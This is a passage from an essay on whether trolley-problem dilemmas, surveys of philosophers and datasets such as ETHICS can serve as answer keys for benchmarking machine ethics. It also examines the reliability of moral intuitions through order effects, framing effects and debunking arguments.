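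These majorities don't show that most philosophers hold both of the verdicts that testers tend to count as correct in the trolley problem, which are to throw the switch and not to push the man. Anyone willing to push would presumably also throw the switch. If so, the 22% who would push are among the 63% who would switch, which leaves at most about 41% who hold both verdicts. The combination would then be a minority view among philosophers, though it may still be the most popular one.

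A benchmark with two options would have to mark every "other" response wrong. For Switch, PhilPapers lists 8% of respondents as undecided, 6% as thinking there was no fact of the matter, and 5% as finding the question too unclear to answer. The figures for Footbridge are similar, at 9%, 5% and 4%.

The wording also limits what a tester can take from the survey. Thomson argued that the bystander *may* throw the switch, which does not imply that he ought to. A philosopher who agreed with her could reject both of the survey's answers, and some apparently did, since the word "permissible" came up nine times among the 63 respondents with an alternative view. HERA's double-effect principle also judges whether an act is permissible, so scoring it against "one ought to switch" would compare answers to two different questions.

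The mismatch is worse for the experience machine. The survey question was whether the respondent would enter, not whether there is good reason to refuse, and even a hedonist might stay out. On a separate question, 13% of respondents favoured hedonism or a similar view on which only experience matters to well-being. About the same share would enter the machine, but the totals alone do not show that they are the same people.

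Expert opinion also changes. In a set of comparable departments, the share of respondents who would not switch rose from 8% in 2009 to 12% in 2020. The change is small, but it is among the ten largest that Bourget and Chalmers found.

The survey had no question about the prisoner's dilemma or the veil of ignorance. Its closest question to the prisoner's dilemma was Newcomb's problem, in which a very good predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller prize behind. This resembles playing the prisoner's dilemma against your exact copy, because in both cases your choice is evidence about something it does not cause. Of the philosophers surveyed, 31% would take only the closed box, 39% would take both, and 31% gave some other response.

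Even a large majority of philosophers might be wrong. Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers' views could be a guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but they do not claim that it does. Their figures are good evidence of what philosophers think about the trolley problem, but anyone who uses them as an answer key has to argue separately that philosophers are right.

### The charge of a category mistake

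In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that no such argument could succeed. He considers scoring machines on dilemmas a category mistake, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not, like asking what colour a number is.

The argument starts from the way philosophers change the details of a dilemma until people's intuitions change, and then look for a principle that explains the difference. Foot was writing about abortion, and trolleys were useful because people have fewer fixed opinions about them. According to LaCroix, the result is only a conditional statement: if your intuitions are roughly like this, then this principle explains why. It does not establish what anyone should do at the switch. If two people's intuitions differ, neither is mistaken, because a dilemma is designed to have no right answer.

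A benchmark needs right answers, and testers usually take them from surveys. LaCroix points out that a system's score then measures how closely it matches average opinion. Researchers who forget that the survey data stand in for moral facts will report that a system is ethical when they have only shown that it is conventional.

The substitution involves a step from "is" to "ought", in this case from what people want to what a car should do. "The car ought to save the larger group" does not follow from "most people would save the larger group" without a further premise, such as that a car ought to do what most people want. Someone could defend that premise, perhaps on the grounds that everyone shares the roads and should have a say in how cars behave. But the premise is itself a moral principle, and no survey of crash preferences can establish it.

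### Hard questions and questions without answers

LaCroix's point about surveys is correct, but the claim that dilemmas have no right answer is much harder to accept. LaCroix first says that a dilemma has no clear solution, then rephrases this as a problem that is "inherently difficult, by design". These are different claims, because a problem can be difficult by design and still have an answer, as exam questions do.

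In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane distinguish several things that people call moral dilemmas. If you pass a collapsed child on your way to meet a friend for coffee, you must either break your promise or leave the child, but nobody outside a psychology laboratory would call this a dilemma. In a genuine dilemma, there are strong moral reasons against every option, and it is appropriate to feel torn. Their example is a soldier who has to leave injured civilians to die because stopping would endanger the rest of the unit and break direct orders. The soldier may be sure that leaving is right and still be distressed by it for years.

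Philosophers often use "dilemma" more narrowly, for situations where every option is wrong. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call these "ultimate" dilemmas and note that philosophers disagree about whether any exist. The best-known candidate is Sophie's choice, in which a mother must pick one of her two children to be murdered or see both murdered. Some philosophers think she does wrong whatever she chooses, while others think she does nothing wrong by saving one child, however terrible it feels. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane do not count Switch as an ultimate dilemma, because most philosophers think throwing the switch is the right thing to do.

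A dilemma can be tragic and still have a right answer, though some dilemmas lack a single right answer. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a hospital director with one liver and two dying boys. If nothing distinguishes the boys, neither choice is better. A tester should leave such a case out or accept both answers. But Switch is not symmetrical in this way, since five people are on one track and one is on the other.

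The survey cannot prove that switching is right because, as LaCroix could reply, its popularity is just another fact about philosophers. But the claim was that dilemmas by their nature lack right answers, and a soldier who knows what to do and hates doing it is a counterexample. Few philosophers seem to share LaCroix's view of Switch either, since only 6% of those surveyed said there was no fact of the matter.

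### Counterexamples need verdicts

Philosophers also use thought experiments to refute theories, and a refutation needs a verdict. Foot's hospital gas case works like this:

1. If the doctrine of double effect told us everything about when we may cause harm, the hospital could make the gas that saves five patients and kills a sixth.
2. The hospital may not make the gas.
3. So the doctrine does not tell us everything about when we may cause harm.

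If the case has no right answer, the second premise is not true, and the argument fails. Nozick's argument against hedonism also fails if the experience machine case has no right answer, because it requires that we really have reason to refuse the machine.

LaCroix accepts this consequence, at least for an example from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but don't seem to have knowledge. A simple case of this type is someone who reads the time from a normally reliable clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. LaCroix says that Gettier's success was sociological, because it showed only that many philosophers share an intuition. On this view, if they had all firmly agreed to define knowledge as justified true belief, the cases would not have been counterexamples.

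But changing a definition does not change what people were asking about. The person with the stopped clock was right by luck, whatever we call that. Similarly, if everyone agreed to use "permissible" to mean "producing the most well-being", the surgeon who cuts up a healthy person to save five would be acting permissibly in the new sense, but people would still want to know whether to stop the surgeon.

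LaCroix can avoid the difficulty by reading counterexamples as conditionals too. The gas case then shows that double effect fails to explain the intuitions of people who think the hospital may not make the gas. This position is consistent, but it conflicts with how most moral philosophers would describe their work. Foot, for example, wanted to learn something about abortion from simpler cases. If those cases show only how her readers happen to feel, the principle she drew from them explains her readers' feelings about abortion but gives them no reason to change their minds.

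A footnote in LaCroix's paper also makes the charge of a category mistake look too strong. LaCroix allows there that testers could use dilemmas to validate a system if philosophers determined that a utilitarian calculation was the correct theory, but adds that nobody has determined this. A real category mistake, such as asking what colour a number is, would remain one whatever we discovered. If finding the right theory would give us the answers to dilemmas, then dilemmas have answers that testers don't know.

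LaCroix could reply that the difference does not help a tester, who has no answer key either way. That is a good reply for validation, but it does not apply to verification, because a tester can check that a program follows double effect without knowing whether double effect is true. LaCroix describes dilemmas as both validation mechanisms and verification tools, without separating the two.

### The claim that no one can benchmark ethics

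LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) extend the criticism from dilemmas to all ethical benchmarks, which they consider impossible. A benchmark for recognising animals in photographs works because each photograph has a correct label. A moral benchmark could work the same way only if moral questions had correct labels and we could find out what they are.

This assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or on local custom. Anti-realists deny it in several ways. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude, so it is neither true nor false. Error theorists think that it is meant to state a moral fact, but is false because there are none. LaCroix and Luccioni object that AI researchers take realism for granted, though they do not argue that it is false.

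They argue that there is something to measure only if realism is true, and that even then nobody could measure it, because the world contains far too many possible situations for any dataset to cover. The rare ones are hard to collect and can be the most dangerous.

The first half of this argument supports a weaker conclusion than impossibility. In the 2020 survey, 62% of philosophers favoured moral realism and 26% favoured anti-realism, so realism is contested but respectable. It may still be true, but a researcher who relies on it should say so, as with any other disputed assumption.

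LaCroix and Luccioni can answer that a realist still has to know the moral facts, and here the survey supports them. In normative ethics, 32% of respondents favoured deontology, 31% consequentialism and 37% virtue ethics, with some choosing more than one. Most philosophers may think that moral questions have answers, but they have not agreed on a theory that would give those answers.

However, people can know the answer to a case without knowing which theory is correct. If a robot can either bake its user a cake or kill them, anyone can be more certain that it should bake the cake than that utilitarianism or any rival theory is true. Philosophers rely on such judgements when they reject a theory for getting an easy case wrong. A benchmark of easy cases could therefore have a trustworthy answer key before anyone settles which theory is correct. This would refute the claim that no ethical benchmark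 is possible, but not LaCroix's narrower argument, because the benchmark would leave out all the dilemmas.

An anti-realist would say that there is no moral fact even about the cake case. But LaCroix and Luccioni also make moral judgements, for instance that some standard computer vision tasks reinforce sexism and are ethically problematic. If people can responsibly make such judgements without first proving realism, it is hard to see why they can't use them to write an answer key.

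### Rare situations

Suppose a driverless car meets a certain dangerous situation on one trip in a million. A fleet that makes three million trips has a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, but a test set of 10,000 trips chosen at random has a 1% chance of including it. The fleet will therefore probably face situations that the testers never saw, as LaCroix and Luccioni say.

But this is true of tests in general. A driving examiner sees a learner for less than an hour, on a few roads and in one kind of weather, yet nobody concludes that driving can't be tested. The examiner's marks can be correct for everything the learner did and still be a poor guide to how the learner will drive on black ice. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that mistakes matter more in ethics, because a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can only lose the game. That is a good reason to demand more evidence before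 relying on a system, but higher stakes don't stop a test question from having a right answer.

Testers can also write cases about rare situations instead of choosing cases at random. The trolley problem is an extreme example, since hardly anyone will ever stand at that switch. Hand-written cases still can't cover every situation, because testers have to think of them first.

### Scoring against stated values

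An anti-realist can also build a benchmark, by scoring systems against something other than moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni discuss a comparison with unicorns, which don't exist. A vision system can still learn to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses and zebras, and a tester can score its answers. Perhaps a tester can score moral answers in the same way, even if there are no moral facts.

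They call the analogy faulty. The labels for unicorns are accurate because real pictures exist and people agree about what a unicorn looks like. The moral equivalent would be data about conventions or preferences, which also exist. A tester can score a system against those, but would be measuring agreement with a convention, and conventions differ from place to place. LaCroix gives much the same answer in an earlier paper to an anti-realist who says that public opinion is the best available standard. LaCroix accepts this but considers it beside the point, because researchers often present what they have measured as ethics.

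By this stage the two sides agree on most things. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, suggest that researchers make claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". A tester can make such a claim about many of the systems in the earlier sections. For example, Lindner and colleagues' program complies with double effect, as they define it, in Switch. Checking the claim takes a set of cases and a rule for scoring answers, so the check is still a benchmark. LaCroix and Luccioni want to change how its result is described.

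*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, a logic paper by Naumov and Yew (2021), shows that one can cleanly separate the case from the values. It defines a dilemma as a forced choice in which the agent, whatever it does, knowingly makes one of several listed outcomes happen. This definition doesn't make any of the outcomes right. The moral view comes in separately, as a cost for each action and a limit on the cost that the agent will accept.

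In one of Naumov and Yew's examples, a car has four options that are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people. If the cost of an option is the number of deaths above the unavoidable minimum, the costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2. If the limit on cost is zero, the car has to take the first or the third option. Naumov and Yew also consider a policy of saving the people in the car first, which a Mercedes-Benz manager described in 2016 and the company later retracted. Under that policy, only deaths inside the car count towards the cost. If only the second option spares the passengers, the car must take it and kill nine people outside. The facts are the same under both policies, and each policy gives a definite answer that a tester can score.

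A strict rule also fits this scheme. Someone who thinks that pushing a man off a bridge is wrong whatever the results can give pushing an infinite penalty, so that pushing is forbidden under any finite limit.

Scoring against stated values still leaves a moral question, because somebody has to choose the values. LaCroix and Luccioni see this as an advantage, since the choice becomes visible and other people can object to it. They give the example of a car maker whose vehicle scores well on Moral Machine data and who advertises it as more ethical than competitors' cars. The maker could accurately say that the car agrees with the average visitor to the Moral Machine website, and buyers could decide how much that matters.

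They add that even if utilitarianism were correct, a tester would still have to ask whose utility counts. The standard utilitarian answer is that everyone's counts equally. The harder questions are whether "everyone" includes animals and people not yet born, and how a program could estimate the effects on them. These are serious problems for anyone writing an answer key, but they concern how to apply the theory and do not make its answers relative to whoever is asking.

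### An audit of one answer key

Researchers already use imperfect answer keys, whether or not an ideal one could exist. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) examined the ETHICS dataset, which they describe as probably the most cited dataset for testing the ethical abilities of language models. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both have professional training in philosophy, themselves labelled 100 random items from each of the three parts that its makers based on moral theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics).

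The utilitarian items are pairs of short scenarios, and the system has to say which is more pleasant. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin disagreed with the dataset's label for 19% of a sample of 100 pairs, so the rate for the whole utilitarian part could plausibly be between about 12% and 28%. They also found that 17% of the utilitarian items and 8% of the deontological ones needed more context to answer correctly. A system could get 18% of the deontological items right just by knowing what is physically impossible.

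If the auditors' labels are right, about 19% of the original labels are wrong, and a system that judged every pair correctly would score about 81%. To score 90%, a system would have to agree with at least 9 of the 19 wrong labels in every 100 pairs, so above about 81% a higher score would mean worse judgement. LaCroix and Luccioni cite an average error rate of 3.3% for commonly used machine-learning datasets.

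However, the 19% is a rate of disagreement, and the auditors may be wrong about some of the pairs. Training in philosophy does not obviously make them better judges of which of two experiences would be more pleasant than the paid online workers who labelled the dataset, though they consider their own labels more expert. ETHICS was also supposed to contain only questions with a clear answer.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin raise a further objection that better labels could not fix. Rule utilitarians also follow rules, choosing those with the best consequences, so a system can answer the deontological items correctly without reasoning like a deontologist. The utilitarian items treat pleasantness as all that matters to well-being, which leaves out every utilitarian who is not a hedonist. If one of the pairs compared a blissful life in Nozick's machine with an ordinary life outside it, the answer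 key would favour the machine. A utilitarian who thinks that contact with reality is part of a good life could prefer the ordinary life, and that answer would be marked wrong.

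## How reliable the intuitions are

Anyone who bases an answer key on judgements about easy cases, such as cake or death, is using intuitions as evidence. Experiments on trolley cases have made this practice harder to defend, but less so than its harshest critics think.

### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

The standard defence comes from Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), and again in *A Theory of Justice*, he started from considered judgements, which people make with confidence when they are calm, know the facts and have nothing to gain from the answer. He then looked for principles that would produce the same judgements. Where they conflicted, he revised either the principles or the judgements until the two agreed, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

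Rawls treated the veil of ignorance the same way. He was surer that religious persecution is unjust than that he had described the original position correctly, so if the parties behind the veil chose principles that allowed persecution, he would have had reason to revise his description.

He later distinguished a narrow form of reflective equilibrium from a wide one. In the narrow form, people only make their existing views consistent, so a consistent racist could reach it. In the wide form, they also consider rival theories and the arguments for them. The philosopher Norman Daniels described the wide form in 1979 as a three-way fit between judgements, principles and background theories, which include theories about people and society. The difference matters for the experiments below because, in the wide form, evidence that a judgement depends on something irrelevant is a reason to revise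 it, while the narrow form has no obvious way to use such evidence.

Defenders of the method say that moral theorists have nowhere else to start. Someone who ignored every judgement about cases could not explain what was wrong with a theory that permitted torture for fun. The method also allows any judgement to be revised. But if most of a person's judgements are prejudices, a theory that fits them will be prejudiced too. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer made this objection in the 1970s, suggesting that many of our moral convictions are left over from religions and customs that we no longer accept.

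### Learning principles from ethicists' verdicts

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson modeled a program on Rawls's 1951 paper. They explain in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) that they wanted to solve a problem in W. D. Ross's theory, which gives people several duties but no rule for choosing between them when they conflict. Their test case was the kind that their program MedEthEx advises on, in which a patient refuses a treatment and the doctor can accept the refusal or try again.

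They scored each option on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, preventing harm, and doing good. Scores ran from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for strong fulfilment. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, understands the consequences, and risks only mild complications. The scores are:

| Option | Autonomy | Preventing harm | Doing good |
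|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Adding up the rows gives 0 for accepting the patient's refusal and 1 for trying again, so a program that weighted the duties equally would press the patient to reconsider. Anderson and Anderson say medical ethicists would accept the refusal, so the program needed a different rule.

This type of dilemma has 18 possible sets of scores. Anderson and Anderson took the correct answers from a discussion by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and gave the program four of them. It learned a principle that gave the correct answer for the other 14. Under this principle, a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. Anderson and Anderson believe nobody had stated this principle before, although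 the ethicists' judgements implied it.

If ethicists give different verdicts on two cases with the same scores, Anderson and Anderson conclude that the scoring has left out a relevant feature or is too coarse, so they add a duty or more levels. Unlike Rawls, they don't consider that the ethicists may have made a mistake in one of the cases. If the verdicts differed only because the ethicists were tired when they judged the second case, the program would search for a moral difference that did not exist.

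In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues allow both principles and intuitions to be revised. In their "computational reflective equilibrium", researchers write principles as logic, mathematics or code, and measure intuitions by surveying representative samples of experts and the public. They compare the two on test cases, using measures such as accuracy and bias. If the two conflict, they revise one or the other and test again.

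For example, an algorithm might follow the reasonable-sounding principle that kidneys should go to the patients in the best general health. An evaluation might then show that poorer patients receive fewer kidneys because they tend to have more illnesses. The researchers would realise that the principle left out something they care about, so they would rewrite it and repeat the evaluation.

The procedure doesn't specify which side should give way in a conflict. Awad and colleagues leave that to "collective reflection and cooperative scientific work". They also suggest that a system might follow the beliefs the public would hold without ignorance, confusion or bias, instead of those it holds now. To work out what those beliefs would be, researchers need to be able to recognise a biased judgement.

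### Order effects among philosophers

One way to find a bias is to change something that should make no difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The order changed the answers of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect was endorsed by 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch before a Footbridge-type case and 46% of those who saw them in the opposite order.

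These philosophers may not have thought much about trolley cases, or may have answered too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested both explanations with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone saw Switch and either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of a runaway boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and variants of the case.

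Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. These are the averages for all participants:

| Case | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People judged throwing the switch to be slightly good if they considered it first, and slightly bad if they had just judged one of the other cases. They judged pushing to be bad in either order.

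The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second. The order must therefore have changed the answers of at least about a fifth of participants, though it may not have affected most of the others.

Philosophers were no less affected than other academics. Instructions to reflect did not reduce the effect, and neither did familiarity with the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or a stable opinion about it beforehand. The share of professors specialising in ethics who rated the two cases equally rose from 26% to 56%, compared with 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The difference between these groups could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that specialists' judgements are more stable.

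The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that people may learn something from the first case. Someone who has just thought about the hiker may notice a moral problem with throwing the switch that they would otherwise have missed, which would be a good reason to change their answer. Such learning is less plausible for experts who have known both cases for years, but the ratings alone cannot rule it out, because participants gave the first rating before they saw the second case.

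The question about double effect avoids this problem because everyone answered it after seeing both cases. In the 2015 study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, so the earlier finding that order affects philosophers' principles did not replicate.

However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a larger bias that learning cannot explain. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials choose one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 200 people, and the second has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths. On the first scenario of this type they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described people being saved, and 79% did when the options described people dying.

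Some psychologists think this framing effect can be rational, because "200 people will be saved" might mean "at least 200". But philosophers who know the example presumably know that the numbers are exact, and those who reported familiarity or expertise were no less affected.

### Whether philosophers are experts at all

Philosophers who rely on intuitions could accept that most people's intuitions are unreliable but argue that training improves them, as it improves judgement in law or mathematics. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's. If they are merely different, philosophers may just have biases of their own.

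In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five biases. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise that diverts a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants judged whether he should make the noise. The question described the result to some of them as "the five swimmers being saved" and to others as "the fisherman being killed". The wording significantly affected laypeople's judgments but not philosophers'.

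The philosophers did no better than the laypeople on the study's version of the disease problem, which produced the biggest effect of the five scenarios. Across all five, both groups were biased, and the philosophers' bias was slightly but not significantly smaller. Earlier research had reported that philosophers judge an action differently depending on whether they or someone else performed it, but the study did not find this bias.

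Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may be less swayed than other people by some irrelevant factors, but that only experiments can show which ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use experts' verdicts as an answer key without first testing the experts.

### Agreement and disagreement across countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used the Moral Machine website to ask 70,000 people about Switch, Loop and Footbridge. On average across the countries, 81% thought the bystander should sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Support for the sacrifice followed the same order in every country, which would be unlikely if the intuitions were mostly noise.

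Responses to Loop are closer to those for Switch than to those for Footbridge, which fits Thomson's view of Loop better than it fits a strict ban on using someone as a means. Surprisingly, a narrow majority in this survey favoured pushing in Footbridge, although testers usually count "don't push" as the correct answer. Only 22% of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured pushing.

The sample may explain part of this gap. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men, and they cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen in recent decades. They acknowledge that their volunteers were not representative of their countries' populations.

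Support also varied between countries. People were more willing to sacrifice someone where it is easy to leave old friends and make new ones, with correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. One possible reason is that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, and this distrust does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If that explanation is right, some people reject the sacrifice partly because of how endorsing it would make them look. But a correlation between countries does not establish the cause.

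In a separate project, Bence Bago and colleagues repeated earlier American experiments in 45 countries (*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, 2022). According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, people in all 45 were more favourable to the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge. Bago and colleagues also found that people everywhere were less willing to accept a sacrifice that required physical force. In Western countries, force mattered more when the agent used the victim as a means, but the evidence for this was inconclusive elsewhere.

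Awad and colleagues take the shared ordering as a sign of basic mental processes rather than local norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this inference. Even if they are right, basic mental processes can produce mistakes that a computer program should not copy, such as the wrong answers most people give to certain probability problems.

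### Imaginary trolleys and real shocks

People may also be wrong about what they would do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), students saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The five would receive a painful but non-lethal electric shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know this in advance, and most felt very uncomfortable.

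Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16% did not press the button. In a separate group of 83 who only read about the situation, 34% said they would not press it.

All the students had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas. Those who favoured sacrifice in the dilemmas were more likely to say that they would press the button, but answers to the dilemmas did not significantly predict what students did with the real cages. However, students who had favoured sacrifice pressed the button faster, and had fewer doubts and less discomfort about their decision.

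The failed prediction is weaker evidence than it first appears. Two other psychologists, Evans and Brandt, pointed out that the link was not significantly weaker for the real cages than for the imaginary ones. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accepted this and agreed that the study was too small to settle the question.

In a later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the shocks were real and the potential victims were people instead of mice. The 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person. This time, answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest".

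Each participant then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Switching does not mean that their judgement was unreliable, because someone had already suffered by the second round, and that could reasonably affect who should suffer next.

The experiments with shocks are better evidence of how well people's moral judgements predict their behaviour than of whether those judgements are correct. Someone can correctly judge that an action is wrong and do it anyway, so a gap between judgement and behaviour doesn't show which of them is mistaken.

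### The debunking arguments

Order effects show that some intuitions are unstable. Debunking arguments go further and try to show that even a stable intuition deserves little weight, because of where it comes from. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer applied this idea to Footbridge, using brain-imaging research by the psychologist Joshua Greene. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People object to pushing the man more than to throwing the switch because pushing involves close physical violence, which provokes a strong emotional reaction.
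2. Whether someone kills at close range or with a lever makes no moral difference.
3. So we should not give weight to the feeling that pushing is worse.

Singer's explanation for the first step is evolutionary. For most of human history, people could only attack each other at close range, so they evolved an aversion to that kind of violence. Railway switches are too recent for people to have evolved a similar aversion to killing with them.

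Greene later compared the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional reactions, which work well for problems that we, our culture or our ancestors have experience with. For unfamiliar problems, he thinks we should switch to manual mode and reason deliberately, and he expects this to favour consequentialism.

The ratings in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study help check the first step. They averaged 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. Push and Drop both use a person to stop the boxcar, but only Push involves physical contact, so contact accounts for about half of the difference between Push and Switch. The other half is the difference between Drop and Switch, which both involve a lever, though only Drop uses the person as a means. Singer's argument could explain away the half due to contact, but it does not apply to the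 other half, which the doctrine of double effect predicts.

The mouse experiment is also a difficulty for Greene. If emotion makes people refuse to harm one to save several, they should refuse more often in a real dilemma than in an imaginary one, but the students refused less often in the real one. The result is not decisive, because the victims were mice and the students only had to press a button.

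In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), the philosopher Edouard Machery argues that philosophers should suspend judgement about many of their favourite cases, whichever theory the verdicts support. He thinks our judgements about these cases are unreliable because the cases tend to be unusual, they separate features that normally go together, and they contain vivid details irrelevant to the philosophical question. The experience machine, for instance, separates enjoying a friendship from having one, and adds a tank and electrodes. Machery also points to experiments in which irrelevant factors change people's judgements.

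Formal encodings like HERA's leave out the vivid details, but those details can still influence the verdicts that the programmers hope to reproduce, because the verdicts come from people who read the story.

### Replies to the debunkers

Some of the verdicts are less stable than others. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects only ratings of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when they have just judged an unacceptable one. The later ratings mostly fit this. The rating for Switch moved by a full point and crossed the neutral mark, while the rating for Push moved by 0.3 and stayed well on the bad side. On this evidence, the objection to pushing is more secure than the approval of switching. This is awkward for utilitarians who want to keep the verdict on Switch and discard the one on Footbridge.

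Stability doesn't answer Singer, though, because a misleading emotion could also be stable. The philosopher Selim Berker gives a better reply in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), where he addresses the second step of Singer's argument. No experiment can show that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, because that is a moral claim, and people accept it because it seems right to them. Psychologists can find out what causes the judgement, but we still need a moral intuition to decide whether the cause is a bad one.

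Debunkers can reply that this intuition is widely shared. About six in ten of the philosophers in the 2015 study said that harming someone personally is neither better nor worse than harming them impersonally. But judgements about principles can shift too. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that personal harm was morally better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

The debunker may also need other intuitions. Utilitarians think that suffering is bad and that everyone's suffering counts equally. Evolution can easily explain why creatures dislike pain, so if an evolutionary explanation were enough to discredit a belief, it would also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Singer answers that some moral beliefs, such as the belief that five deaths are worse than one, come from reason rather than from our evolutionary past. His critics can fairly ask whether he has any grounds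 for this other than finding those beliefs obvious.

Horne and Livengood similarly argue that perception has order effects too, and nobody concludes that we should stop trusting our eyes. Schwitzgebel has replied that what matters is how large and common the effects are, which is a question for experiments.

Machery's argument is harder to turn against itself because he rejects only intuitions about cases with the features he describes, so he can still rely on ordinary judgements. His critics have to argue instead that unusual cases are not as misleading as he thinks. The evidence so far is mixed. The judgement about pushing stays fairly stable when the order of the cases changes, but philosophers' choices in the disease problem depend heavily on the wording.

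None of this requires giving up reflective equilibrium. Debunkers revise a judgement by combining a psychological finding with a moral premise, as wide reflective equilibrium recommends. They go wrong only if they claim that the psychological finding alone justifies the revision.

### Telling an error from a value

When a program's output conflicts with an intuition, either may be wrong. The LessWrong essay *Human errors, human values* discusses this problem using Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley program, which rules out pushing the man. The programmers saw this as a success in modelling morality. The essay says they used their effort to "cripple a reasoning system by encoding human irrationality into its logic". It argues that there is no point in trying to build human values into a machine until someone has a general procedure for telling a value from an error.

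The essay suggests starting by agreeing that only utilitarian ethics is valid, but that would settle the dispute over Footbridge by assuming the answer.

A reader commenting below the essay suggests a better approach, which is to look for symmetries. Two cases that are equivalent in every way that matters should get the same verdict, and if they don't, at least one verdict is wrong. Awad and colleagues likewise require a computational theory to treat cases with the same relevant features alike.

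To use this as a test, researchers first have to say which features matter. They then change something else and see whether the verdict changes. The 2015 study contains four such comparisons, although its designers did not intend all of them as tests of consistency:

| What changes | Result | Who thinks it should make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Switch comes second instead of first | Rating rises from 3.2 to 4.2 | Almost everyone |
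| "Die" replaces "saved" in the disease problem | Philosophers choosing the gamble rise from 32% to 79% | Almost everyone |
| A push replaces a trapdoor | Rating rises from 4.5 to 5.3 | Utilitarians and defenders of double effect |
| A trapdoor under a person replaces a switch on the track | Rating rises from 3.7 to 4.5 | Utilitarians |

The first two rows show errors under almost any moral theory, while the others show errors only if a particular theory is right. Checking for consistency can therefore expose some mistakes without assuming a theory, but it cannot settle disagreements between theories, because these are partly about which cases are equivalent.

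The test also doesn't show which of two conflicting verdicts is mistaken, such as when throwing the switch seems good if the cases are presented in one order and bad if they are presented in the other. Researchers can easily overlook a relevant difference between cases, as they would if they called people inconsistent for sharing out the electric shocks.

This test would give the Andersons' program the missing third option. If ethicists give different verdicts on two cases with the same scores, the researchers could present the cases again in a different order and wording. If the difference disappears, it was probably an error, and the program doesn't need a new duty. If it persists, the ethicists may be responding to something the scores leave out.

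A rule-based program such as HERA passes the first test automatically, because its verdict on Switch does not depend on which case came before it. It does better than the philosophers in this respect, but so would a program that forbade every action.

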